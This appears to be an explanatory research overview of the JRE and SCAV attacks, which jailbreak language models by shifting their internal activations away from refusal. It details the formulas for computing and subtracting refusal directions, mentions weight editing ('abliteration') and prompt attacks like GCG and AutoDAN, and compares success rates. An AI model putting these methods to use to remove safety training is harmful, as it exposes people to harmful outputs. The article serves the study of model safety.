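# Jailbreaking language models through their internal representations: the JRE and SCAV attacks

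## What does it mean to jailbreak a model through its activations?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train the chat versions of these models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is any method that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request its training taught it to refuse. Most jailbreaks change the wording of the request. A smaller group leaves the wording alone and changes the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing the words.

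Two jailbreaks of this smaller group appeared in 2024. Li, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Jailbreaking through the Lens of Representation Engineering*, studied a method they had first named JRE ("Jailbreaking LLMs through Representation Engineering"). Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks in Open-source LLMs through Concept Activation Vector*, introduced SCAV, the Safety Concept Activation Vector. With either method, the attacker can write the harmful request in plain words and get the model to answer by shifting its activations away from a pattern linked to refusal.

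### From layer to layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model family that Meta released for download in 2023, that vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. It then passes through a stack of 32 layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out what happens at each layer. Leaving out some details, and writing xᵢ for the vector at position i, the layer makes two additions:

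xᵢ ← xᵢ + attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ ← xᵢ + MLP(xᵢ)

The attention step combines information from the vectors of the current token and every token before it. The MLP, a small neural network, works on each token's vector separately. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. A token's activation at a given layer, which Xu and colleagues often call an "embedding", is the running total at that point. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

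Attention lets each token's vector draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt. The model uses that vector to compute the probabilities for the first token of the reply. In a chat model, the software wraps each request in a template, so the last token usually belongs to the markers that open the assistant's turn. Any information that determines whether the model answers or refuses must therefore reach the vector at the end of those markers.

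This is why much of the research uses activations from the last token. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) uses them by default. When Zou, Phan and colleagues tested which positions best revealed a model's estimate of how desirable a described situation was, the last token did well in the middle and later layers. Li and colleagues also use the last token, and treat it as a consensus that this token holds the most information in its layer.

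*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions, the first at the instruction itself and the second at the template tokens after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

The opening words of a reply also have an unusually large effect on the rest of it, because every later token depends on them. Xu and colleagues trace many prompt attacks to the observation that a model that starts by agreeing will probably continue to do so.

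### What safety training adds

After its first training, a language model continues text and has no particular habit of refusing requests. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. Arditi and colleagues sort the chat models they studied into two groups by how this further training was done. Some learned from example dialogues in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. Others went through preference optimisation, which raises the probability of replies that raters prefer. Both methods change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes.

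So a refusal of this kind comes from the same layers that produce recipes and essays, not from a separate filter outside the model. (Companies may also run such filters as a different safeguard.) For the model to refuse one request and answer another, the activations must differ somewhere in those layers.

Many researchers hypothesize that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space, with a concept more strongly present the further a vector lies along its direction. Refusal fits this hypothesis surprisingly well. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction per model whose removal sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the direction increased refusals. For example, it made Google's Gemma 7B decline to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that such information could be dangerous.

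The later paper *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or vague instructions. JRE and SCAV need harmful and harmless requests to produce activations that differ in a consistent way, and they need a shift along that difference to change the reply. They don't need refusal to be one direction everywhere, and both compute a separate vector for each layer.

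### Who can reach the activations

Someone who uses a commercial chatbot or a paid API can normally only send text and read the reply, which is called black-box access. White-box access means being able to read and change the model's weights and activations, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it. A white-box attacker also controls everything around the model. As Arditi and colleagues point out, the attacker can leave out the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, which may include safety rules.

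An activation-level attack, which alters activations while the model runs, needs white-box access. A prompt-level attack alters only the text. Five families of prompt-level attack serve as points of comparison for JRE and SCAV:

- Hand-written role play casts the model as a character to whom the usual rules supposedly do not apply. "DAN" and the "grandma exploit" are the best-known examples.
- DeepInception also relies on a template that people wrote, and exploits the model's ability to take on personas within a fiction.
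- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), is an automatic search that uses the model's gradients to find a suffix for the request, often gibberish to a human reader.
- AutoDAN, from *AutoDAN* (2023), uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to produce prompts that look less suspicious than GCG's.
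- ReNeLLM rewrites the request at the level of words and sentences and nests it in a scenario.

A prompt-level attack can still require white-box access. GCG searches for its prompts using gradients, which only white-box access provides, and AutoDAN's search likewise uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs. But both searches produce text, which can then be tried on other models. Suffixes that the GCG researchers designed against the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, an open chat model, nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models too, and Zou and colleagues note that the technique also got past the safeguards of GPT-4, to which outsiders had only black-box access. An attack that changes activations cannot be carried out through a chat window.

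### Reading a concept and changing it

JRE takes its approach from representation engineering, a research programme that Zou and colleagues named and set out in 2023. Much of the earlier work tried to explain neural networks through individual neurons or small circuits. Zou and colleagues instead study activation patterns across whole layers. They ask whether a researcher can read a concept from a pattern, and whether changing the pattern changes the model's behaviour.

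To read a concept, researchers give the model pairs of inputs that differ in that concept, record the activations, and subtract one activation from the other in each pair. If the two inputs are otherwise alike, much of what they share cancels out. Principal component analysis then finds the main axis along which the differences lie, called the "reading vector", v. The dot product of v with a new activation R measures how strongly the concept is present. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

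To change the concept, the simplest operation adds or subtracts the vector:

R′ = R ± v

with v scaled to the strength of effect wanted. A second operation, projection, removes whatever part of R lies along v and leaves the rest untouched. A third is conditional and pushes each activation further in the direction in which it already leans.

Zou and colleagues tried this on harmfulness, in a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model. They derived a reading vector from 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions, and it classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added jailbreaks to the harmful instructions, including a GCG suffix that defeated the model's refusals in the vast majority of cases. The model's activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so the failure occurred somewhere between registering the harm and refusing, and the jailbreaks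 had not worked by disguising the requests as harmless.

They then used the vector to strengthen refusal. Under the GCG suffix, the unmodified model refused 16% of harmful instructions. The conditional operation raised this to 83%, while the share of benign instructions the model followed fell from 98% to 92%. Plain addition raised refusal under the suffix to 81%, but it made the model refuse more benign instructions when no jailbreak was present.

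The same paper reports, almost in passing, what amounts to an activation-level jailbreak. Zou and colleagues derived vectors for emotions and added them to the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The unmodified model complied with none of a set of harmful instructions. It complied with all of them when the happiness vector was added, and with none when the sadness vector was added. The method was built to make models safer, but this result shows that it could also make them less safe, even with a vector that was not aimed at refusal.

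### The normal of a classifier

SCAV borrows from earlier work on image recognition. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) studied whether a network that labels pictures relies on concepts a person would recognise, such as stripes when it labels a zebra. They collected pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, recorded the network's activations at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.

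A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b from an activation x. The points where the score is zero form a flat boundary that separates most of the striped examples from most of the random ones. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary (its "normal"), and moving x in the direction of w raises the score faster than moving it the same distance in any other direction. Kim and colleagues call w, which points towards the striped side, the concept activation vector.

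A concept activation vector can be used to measure how much a concept, such as "striped", contributes to a network's label, such as "zebra". Let h(x) be the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activation x, and let v be the concept activation vector for "striped", scaled to length one. Then ∇h(x)·v is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves a tiny step towards "striped". The share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive indicates how consistently the concept counts towards the label. Xu and colleagues replace stripes with the concept "instructions that LLMs should refuse to follow" and take a step large enough to change the model's reply.

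The classifier's normal and the difference between the two groups' averages both point from one group towards the other, but their directions can differ. If a dimension varies a lot within both groups, a classifier can learn to give it little weight even when the averages differ along it.

Kim and colleagues also warned that any two sets of examples yield a vector, even two random sets. They therefore retrained the classifier many times, typically 500, against fresh random examples, and kept only concepts whose effect was consistent. A classifier trained on harmful and harmless requests to a language model could likewise separate the two sets perfectly by topic or vocabulary, without finding anything the model uses when it refuses. Zou and colleagues argue more generally that reading a concept accurately from a model's activations shows only a correlation, and that showing a cause requires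 an intervention. A successful attack is one such intervention, so it also tests whether the model uses what the classifier found.

### Changes that last and changes that do not

JRE and the basic form of SCAV change the model's activations while it runs, leaving its stored weights unchanged. The attacker can turn the change off, adjust its strength, or apply it only to some requests, but every run of the attack needs software that can access the model's layers.

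An attacker can also edit the model's weights instead of changing its activations at run time. Arditi and colleagues showed that the two methods are mathematically equivalent for one kind of intervention. If r is a refusal direction of length one, the run-time version replaces each activation x with x − (r·x)r, which erases the part of x along r. The permanent version changes the matrices that write to the residual stream so that their outputs have no component along r. Users now call such an edit abliteration. Anyone can copy the edited model and run it with standard software, without knowing anything about activations.

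The terminology is not settled. "Activation steering" usually refers to changes made at run time. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, counts changes to either activations or weights as representation engineering.

### The history of the two papers

Li and colleagues presented a new attack in a January 2024 paper titled "Open the Pandora's Box of LLMs", whose subtitle gave JRE its name. They later retitled it *Rethinking Jailbreaking through the Lens of Representation Engineering* and shifted the emphasis to why safety-trained models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, a question they said most research had neglected in favor of better attacks. They hypothesized that models refuse because malicious requests trigger particular activation patterns, which they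 named "safety patterns", and they used the attack to test this. They also strengthened the patterns to see whether a model would then resist prompt-level jailbreaks.

The published version came out in January 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, under a third title and with some changes to the author list. In *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that the patterns have little effect on the meaning of the generated text but a crucial effect on how a model behaves under attack.

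SCAV, by contrast, became a broader attack as the paper was revised. Xu and colleagues posted the paper in April 2024. An earlier version, with "open-source LLMs" in its title, covers activation-level attacks on downloadable models, and the experimenter has to choose which layers to change and how strongly. The final version, *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Its method selects those settings automatically and also uses the classifier to generate attack prompts, some of which may transfer to GPT-4. The SCAV framework therefore includes both an activation-level attack and a prompt-level attack, and a success rate reported for "SCAV" could refer to either.

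## How do JRE and SCAV find and suppress the signal behind a refusal?

Both methods start from examples of harmful and harmless requests. JRE averages the differences in activations between matched requests and discards the features that vary most from pair to pair. SCAV trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of request apart, then moves activations to the harmless side of the classifier's boundary.

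### JRE's matched questions

JRE needs pairs of questions that differ as little as possible except in harmfulness. In *Open the Pandora's Box of LLMs*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2024) expanded an earlier collection into JailEval, a set of 90 such pairs, with ten on each of nine topics, including privacy, politics and national security. The two questions in a pair have the same grammatical structure and differ in only one or a few words. One pair consists of a question about how to make a weapon and a question about how to make a cake.

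The attack uses only pairs for which the model refuses the harmful question and answers the harmless one. For each pair i and each layer, it takes the last token's activation for the harmful question, aᵢ, and for the harmless question, cᵢ, and subtracts:

dᵢ = aᵢ − cᵢ

After the subtraction, the difference between the weapon question and the cake question still includes whatever separates weapons from cakes, most of which has nothing to do with refusal. In a pair about privacy, the differences unrelated to refusal are not the same ones.

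Li and colleagues use this variety to find the features (individual numbers in the activation) that reflect whether a question is malicious. They reason that the only constant across pairs on many topics is that the first question is malicious and the second is benign. A feature that reflects this constant should differ by about the same amount in every pair, while a feature that reflects subject matter should differ by a lot in some pairs and little in others. They therefore keep the features whose differences have the lowest variance. The argument fails if the malicious questions also share something else, such as rarer words.

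### The safety pattern

For each feature j, let mⱼ be the mean of its differences across the pairs. JRE ranks the features by variance and keeps a fraction α of them, starting with the lowest. The safety pattern p for that layer is then:

pⱼ = mⱼ if feature j is among those kept

pⱼ = 0 otherwise

When the model processes a harmful request, the attack subtracts a multiple of this pattern from the last token's activation x at every layer:

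x′ = x − βp

The number β sets the strength of the change. Here is a toy case with three pairs and four features, keeping half of the features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 5 | −3 |
| Pair 2 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| Pair 3 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 3 | −1 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2.67 | 8.67 |
| Safety pattern | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

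With β = 0.5, an activation of (3, 1, 4, 2) becomes (2, 1, 4, 2).

The third feature has the largest mean difference and is higher for the harmful question in all three pairs, but JRE drops it because the size of the difference varies too much. JRE keeps the second feature, which adds nothing because it barely differs between harmful and harmless questions. Ranking by variance alone treats a feature that always changes by 2 the same as one that never changes. If JRE kept only one feature in this example, it would keep the second, and the pattern would be all zeros.

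If JRE kept every feature, the pattern would be the mean difference, (2, 0, 3, 0), so JRE is a mean-difference method with a filter. Li and colleagues found that the attack was weak when they kept too few features. Keeping too many made the model repeat itself, which they attribute to the pattern including features that carry the meaning of the text. The best fraction of features to keep varied by model, and the theory behind the method gives no way to calculate it.

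### SCAV's classifier

Xu and colleagues start from labelled examples: 140 malicious instructions from two existing datasets and 140 safe ones that GPT-4 wrote. The method needs only the labels, so the instructions don't have to come in matched pairs. At each layer, SCAV fits a logistic classifier to the activations e:

P_m(e) = sigmoid(w·e + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of zero gives 0.5, and higher scores give results closer to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b so that P_m is high for malicious instructions and low for safe ones. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. A further term penalises large weights.

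P_m is the classifier's estimate of which set of examples an activation resembles. Xu and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the language model itself considers the input malicious, but that is an assumption.

### The smallest sufficient change

Suppose P_m is high for some request. SCAV looks for the smallest shift that brings it down to a chosen threshold P₀. Write the shift as εv, where v is a direction of length one and ε is the distance moved, with a minus sign if the movement is backwards along v. The problem is then:

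minimise |ε| subject to P_m(e + εv) ≤ P₀ and ||v|| = 1

Xu and colleagues minimise the distance because large changes can make the model's output repetitive or irrelevant. The constraint is meant to make the model treat the request as harmless.

The solution takes a few lines of algebra. The sigmoid always rises with the score, so P_m is at most P₀ exactly when the score is at most s₀, the score at which the sigmoid equals P₀. (As a formula, s₀ = ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)).) The constraint becomes:

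w·e + ε(w·v) + b ≤ s₀

The score therefore has to fall by at least w·e + b − s₀. A step of one unit along v changes it by w·v, which equals ||w|| cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and v. No direction of length one can change the score by more than ||w|| per unit, and the only way to reach that rate is to move along the line of w. The best direction and distance are:

v = w / ||w||

ε = (s₀ − b − w·e) / ||w||

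The distance is negative, so the activation moves opposite to w, away from the malicious side. If P_m is already at or below the threshold, SCAV sets ε to zero.

In a two-dimensional toy example, w = (3, 4), b = −15 and e = (3, 2). The score is 9 + 8 − 15 = 2, so P_m is 0.88. The threshold is 0.12, which corresponds to a score of −2. The length of w is 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8) and ε = (−2 − 2) / 5 = −0.8. The new activation is (3 − 0.48, 2 − 0.64) = (2.52, 1.36). Its score is −2, so its P_m equals the threshold of 0.12.

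An activation with a score of −1 would need to move only 0.2 to reach the same threshold. JRE, by contrast, subtracts the same vector for every request once the experimenter has fixed α and β.

### Choosing the layers

SCAV attacks only the layers where its classifier's accuracy on examples held out from training exceeds a set level. In the earliest layers, the model may not yet have formed a concept of safety, and a shift based on an inaccurate classifier would be unnecessary or wrong. In the safety-trained models Vicuna and Llama 2, accuracy passes 95% at the 10th or 11th layer and rises above 98% in the last layers. It is much lower in Alpaca, which has no safety alignment.

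The method then goes through the layers in order. At each eligible layer, it reads the activation, including the effect of any earlier changes, computes P_m, and shifts the activation only if P_m is still above the threshold. Each layer's w and b stay fixed, but the method recalculates the distance of the shift each time.

The order in which layers are changed matters because a shift at one layer carries over into the next. Zou and colleagues had already warned that changes to early layers can weaken the effect of vectors computed in advance for later ones. For one of their own methods, they recommended starting at the earliest layer and recomputing at each step. In SCAV, a successful shift at one layer usually means that the next needs a smaller shift, or none. When Xu and colleagues tested SCAV on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, it changed the middle layers most often and the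 late ones much less. JRE instead subtracts its precomputed pattern at every layer, whether or not the earlier subtractions were already enough.

### Do the other methods cross the boundary?

Xu and colleagues criticise both JRE and RepE, the representation-engineering method of Zou and colleagues, for choosing directions by "potentially misleading heuristics". Both methods look for a vector that describes the overall difference between harmful and harmless activations, but neither requires that vector to move an activation across the boundary between the two groups.

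In the two-dimensional example, moving 0.8 along (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to w, leaves the score at 2 and P_m at 0.88. Changing only the first feature works, but it takes a shift of 1.33 instead of the 0.8 needed parallel to w. Xu and colleagues sketch a case in which JRE's vector is perpendicular to the right direction, which could happen if the features with the steadiest differences had no weight in the classifier. For instance, if w pointed along the third feature in the JRE example, subtracting a multiple of (2, 0, 0, 0) would not change P_m.

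RepE has a different weakness, because its principal component analysis finds the direction in which the differences vary most, whereas JRE keeps the features that vary least. Applied directly to the three differences in the table, the analysis gives roughly (0, 0, 0.5, −0.9), with the largest weight on the fourth feature, whose mean difference is zero. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out that if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, there would be no variation and the analysis could not find a direction. In one of their datasets, the two groups of activations differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one RepE found.

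RepE avoids part of this problem by reversing the subtraction in some pairs. A constant difference then appears as v in some pairs and −v in others, which the analysis detects as variation. But the resulting axis has no sign. *EasySteer* (2025), a paper on steering software, notes that v and −v are equally valid answers, which is why Xu and colleagues say that RepE can push in opposite directions on different runs. Zou and colleagues fix this by using labelled examples to choose the sign afterwards. Xu and colleagues avoided reversed vectors in their own tests by using the pairings that Zou and colleagues had published.

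Xu and colleagues' own measurements also suggest that the worst cases were not typical. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, JRE lowered the average P_m to 0.04% on one set of harmful requests and 0.03% on another, while RepE lowered it to 10% and 7%. On average, both methods moved activations well onto the harmless side. The criticism still applies to the size of the shift, because a vector at an angle to w has to be longer to lower P_m by the same amount. Xu and colleagues report that their direction succeeded more often than the other two when all three shifts were the same size. They wrote their own version of JRE for these tests because its code was not public.

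### Is the classifier's direction the right one?

The proof shows that moving along w is the shortest route to a low P_m, but it may not be the shortest route to a different reply, because a classifier can give weight to features that don't carry the concept. Suppose one feature contains the concept plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. A good classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so w points along (1, −1), although the concept lies along (1, 0). *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, describes a method by Pahde and colleagues (2025) that corrects for this, on the grounds that classifier weights can filter a signal rather than represent it.

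Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for "utility", meaning how desirable a situation is. The direction found by logistic regression classified situations most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed the model's behaviour. The difference between the two groups' means did best overall.

Im and Li give a theoretical reason to prefer the mean difference. Adding it to every activation in one group brings those activations closer to their pairs in the other group, by average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. They then steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on seven behaviours, using multiple-choice questions. For refusal, the mean difference gave 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for the classifier's direction and 64% for RepE's.

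These results count only partly against SCAV. In the dataset that Im and Li plotted, the classifier and the mean difference gave similar directions, and the classifier's vector did worse because it was too short. SCAV calculates the distance separately for each activation instead of using the classifier's vector at a fixed length. The two approaches may also be more similar than the dispute suggests. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a mean-difference vector to one group of activations also lined them up with the other group along a classifier's direction.

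"Optimal" means something different in each paper. Im and Li look for the one vector that fits all the pairs as closely as possible, while Xu and colleagues look for the smallest shift that satisfies their classifier. Neither proof covers what the model then writes, so only experiments can show which direction works better as an attack.

### Scoring prompts with P_m

SCAV's prompt-level version uses the same classifier to choose between candidate prompts. GCG and AutoDAN score a prompt by how likely it makes a particular reply, usually an opening phrase of agreement that the attacker has chosen in advance. Xu and colleagues argue that this probability is an unreliable guide to success, because a model that complies may begin quite differently. They score prompts by P_m instead, and also favour those that change the model's activations less. The closed-form solution doesn't apply here because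 an attacker who can change only the text can't directly control the activations.

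## How well do the attacks work, and how do they compare with jailbreak prompts?

In their designers' own tests, JRE and SCAV each got Llama 2 chat models to answer nearly every harmful request. The significance of these results depends on how the researchers counted successes, because different judges can score the same reply differently. Both teams tested models released in 2023 and the first half of 2024, so the results may not hold for newer models.

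### What counts as a success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse when under attack. The easiest way to measure it is keyword matching. A program searches each reply for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none.

Keyword matching can count failed attacks as successes and successful ones as failures. Gibberish counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrases. When Xu and colleagues changed only the earliest layer of Llama 2, the model's output was all garbled, and keyword matching scored it as a success. After reading the replies, they put the true success rate at zero. Conversely, a reply that gives the harmful information but calls the request "unethical" counts as a failure. This may be why GCG scored 28% by keywords in one of their tests but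 32% when GPT-4 judged whether the replies had answered the request.

Llama Guard, a classifier built on Llama 2, labels replies as safe or unsafe. It covers a fixed list of topics, including violence and criminal planning, so it can label a reply safe even when the model has complied with a request outside that list.

GPT-4 and human judges can read for meaning, but their verdicts depend on what they are asked to judge. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 only whether a reply was "essentially answering the question rather than refusing". Five researchers then checked the replies and marked repetitive or inconsistent ones as failures. In the retitled version of the paper, Li and colleagues instead describe the human check as a search for toxic replies that GPT-4 had missed, although the AdvBench scores for three of the models are the same in both versions.

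Xu and colleagues judge each reply on three criteria. A reply "answers" if it contains any information related to the user's goal. It is "useful" only if someone who had made the request would act on it immediately. It has "language flaws" if it repeats itself, mixes refusal with help, or is vague. Six people applied these criteria, three voting on each reply, and GPT-4's verdicts matched theirs 87% of the time. Each test set had 50 requests, so each request accounts for two percentage points and small differences between attacks mean little.

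### JRE in its own paper

Li and colleagues tested JRE mainly on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. As judged by GPT-4 and humans, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answered 0.39% of them without the attack and 96.92% with it. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 0.77% to 95.96%. Across seven chat models with 6 to 34 billion parameters, JRE's success rate was between 91% and 97%. The Llama 2 results are more informative than those for models with weak safeguards, such as Zephyr 7B, which answered 48% of the requests without an attack.

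For comparison, Li and colleagues list success rates for prompt-level attacks on the smaller Llama 2 model: 65.6% for AutoDAN, 51.2% for ReNeLLM, 43.1% for GCG, 36.4% for DeepInception and 3.5% for a handwritten DAN prompt. They copied these figures from other papers, which used their own judges and search budgets. The gap between JRE and the prompt-level attacks is probably real, but we can't tell from the table how large it is.

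Weakening the safety patterns barely changed the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The smaller Llama 2 model's accuracy fell from 47.04% to 46.89%, and the largest change in six other models was about half a percentage point. The attack therefore left most of the models' knowledge usable. But MMLU only requires a model to pick an option, so it is weak evidence of whether the model can still write several coherent paragraphs.

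### A second team tests JRE

Xu and colleagues found that the replies JRE produced were often poor. They tested it on the smaller Llama 2 model with 50 requests from AdvBench and 50 from StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests. Human judges found 60% of the AdvBench replies and 42% of the StrongREJECT replies useful. About two-thirds of the replies had language flaws. With SCAV, 92% of the AdvBench replies and 90% of the StrongREJECT replies were useful, and 12% and 8% had language flaws. With RepE, 82% of the replies were useful on both sets.

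A stricter judge explains only part of the difference from Li and colleagues' 97%. By keyword matching, JRE succeeded on 100% of AdvBench in Li and colleagues' test but only 80% in Xu and colleagues', even though the two keyword lists are nearly the same. Either the attack worked less well in the second test, or that test's smaller set of requests was harder. Xu and colleagues used the JRE paper's settings but their own code, and they were comparing JRE with their own attack, SCAV, so their figures may understate what JRE can do.

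Their results also show that a low P_m does not guarantee a good answer. JRE pushed the average P_m far lower than RepE did but produced fewer useful replies. This would fit with unnecessarily large changes damaging the text.

SCAV needs very little data. With five pairs of malicious and safe instructions, its average success rate on the smaller Llama 2 model was close to 100%, although only by keyword matching. Even a classifier trained on a single pair could usually distinguish malicious from safe instructions in the later layers. At the 15th layer, its accuracy ranged from 92% to 98% in five runs, but at the 10th layer it ranged from 61% to 87%.

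Xu and colleagues then attacked seven open models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5. The average success rate was 99% when measured by keyword matching, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. GPT-4 judged that the models answered about 92% of the requests and gave useful replies to 87%. The attack worked least well on Qwen 1.5, which gave useful replies to 66% of the AdvBench requests and 78% of the StrongREJECT ones.

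### Activations and prompts under one judge

Xu and colleagues also provide the best-controlled comparison between the two kinds of attack, having run both on the same model with the same requests and the same judge. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, as judged by GPT-4, with AdvBench first and StrongREJECT second. The soft prompt falls between the two kinds of attack because it is a set of optimised vectors that are placed at the model's input but need not correspond to any words.

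| Attack | What it changes | Useful replies | Replies with language flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAV, activation-level | Activations | 92% / 96% | 2% / 10% |
| RepE | Activations | 86% / 92% | 44% / 24% |
| JRE | Activations | 68% / 70% | 70% / 70% |
| Soft prompt | Input vectors | 40% / 38% | 62% / 66% |
| SCAV, prompt-level | Text | 44% / 40% | 52% / 44% |
| AutoDAN | Text | 14% / 10% | 60% / 62% |
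| GCG | Text | 10% / 16% | 76% / 72% |
| DeepInception | Text | 10% / 8% | 60% / 76% |

Every attack on the activations did better than every attack on the text. The clearest comparison is between the two versions of SCAV, because both use the same kind of classifier. SCAV got useful replies to more than 90% of the requests by changing the activations directly, but to 44% and 40% by changing only the wording of the prompt. Those lower rates were still well above the 14% and 16% for the best of the other prompt methods.

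Access explains only part of the difference, because the prompt version's results also depend on how well it searches for its text. A longer or better search might find stronger prompts, so the prompt results in the table, from 2024 searches, are a lower limit on what prompts can do.

In the last column, a plain refusal can count as flawed, because GPT-4 was instructed to rate a reply with no valid information as completely vague. Many of the flaws under the prompt attacks may therefore be refusals. Most of JRE's can't be, because the model answered about three-quarters of the requests under that attack.

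### Prompts carried over to GPT-4

To test whether their prompts also work on a model whose activations they couldn't access, Xu and colleagues sent prompts designed against Llama 2 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Those designed against the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 got useful replies to 60% of the AdvBench requests but only 22% of the StrongREJECT ones. AutoDAN's prompts from the same model got useful replies to 24% and 16%, respectively, and GCG's to 0% and 10%.

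SCAV's lead on StrongREJECT thus amounts to three requests out of 50. More than half of the replies to its prompts had language flaws on either set. The AdvBench result also contains an inconsistency, because the same table reports that GPT-4 answered only 48% of the requests, and a reply can hardly be useful without being an answer. (Another table in the paper gives 66% for what appears to be the same test.)

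Xu and colleagues also pooled the prompts from SCAV, AutoDAN and DeepInception and kept the best result for each request. GPT-4 then gave useful replies to 84% and 54% of requests. These figures matter more to an attacker who can try repeatedly than the success of any one prompt, but they aren't comparable with the single-method scores.

The activation shifts can sometimes transfer too, but only to models whose internals the attacker can access and whose activations have the same length as the original model's. Xu and colleagues found that some transfers between open models had high success rates, as measured by keyword matching, but they could not explain when this would happen.

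### Cost

An activation-level attack requires hardware that can run the model, but most of the work happens once. After the attacker has computed the vectors, each new request needs only a little extra arithmetic. With JRE, the initial work also includes tuning the settings for each model.

Prompt-level attacks often require new work for each request. Li and colleagues report that ReNeLLM took an average of 157 seconds to rewrite one. Some prompts are reusable, however, and anyone with access to a chat window can paste in a handwritten template.

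### Can a prompt produce the same activations?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that when steering shifts a model's activations to make it comply, almost surely no prompt can produce exactly the same activations. "Non-surjective" means that the function from prompts to activations does not reach every point in its target space.

A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are only finitely many prompts, and they produce finitely many activations at any layer. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Adding a vector to one of them gives an activation that a prompt could produce only if the sum exactly equals another of these points.

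To show that it doesn't, take two prompts and a steering vector v. Let x be the activation of the first prompt just before v is added, and x′ an ordinary activation of the second. All three depend on the model's weights, Θ. The squared distance between the steered activation and the ordinary one is:

g(Θ) = ||x′(Θ) − (x(Θ) + v(Θ))||²

A prompt matches the steered activation only if g(Θ) = 0. If the model's MLPs use suitable smooth functions, g is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw will almost surely miss. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which g is not zero, so randomly drawn starting weights give a match with probability zero. To extend this result to trained weights, they use a step from earlier work by Nikolaou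 and colleagues, who showed that different prompts almost surely produce different activations.

The proof covers steering vectors computed as a difference of means, as well as vectors designed to make the two activations coincide. Such a designed vector can make them match at one token, but they almost surely separate at the next. The proof assumes that the same vector is added at every token position. JRE changes only the last token and discards many features, and SCAV recalculates the size of its shift for each activation, so neither exactly fits the theorem. But under the counting argument, there is no reason to expect them to behave differently.

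Mishra and colleagues tested the result on three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one whose activations match. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and model. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt, and the model responded to it normally without steering.

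This search considers only prompts of the same length as the original. Another experiment therefore used longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request, which is a known jailbreaking method. With 32 or more examples, the small Llama model began to comply. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, so the examples and the steering vector led to similar behaviour through different internal activations.

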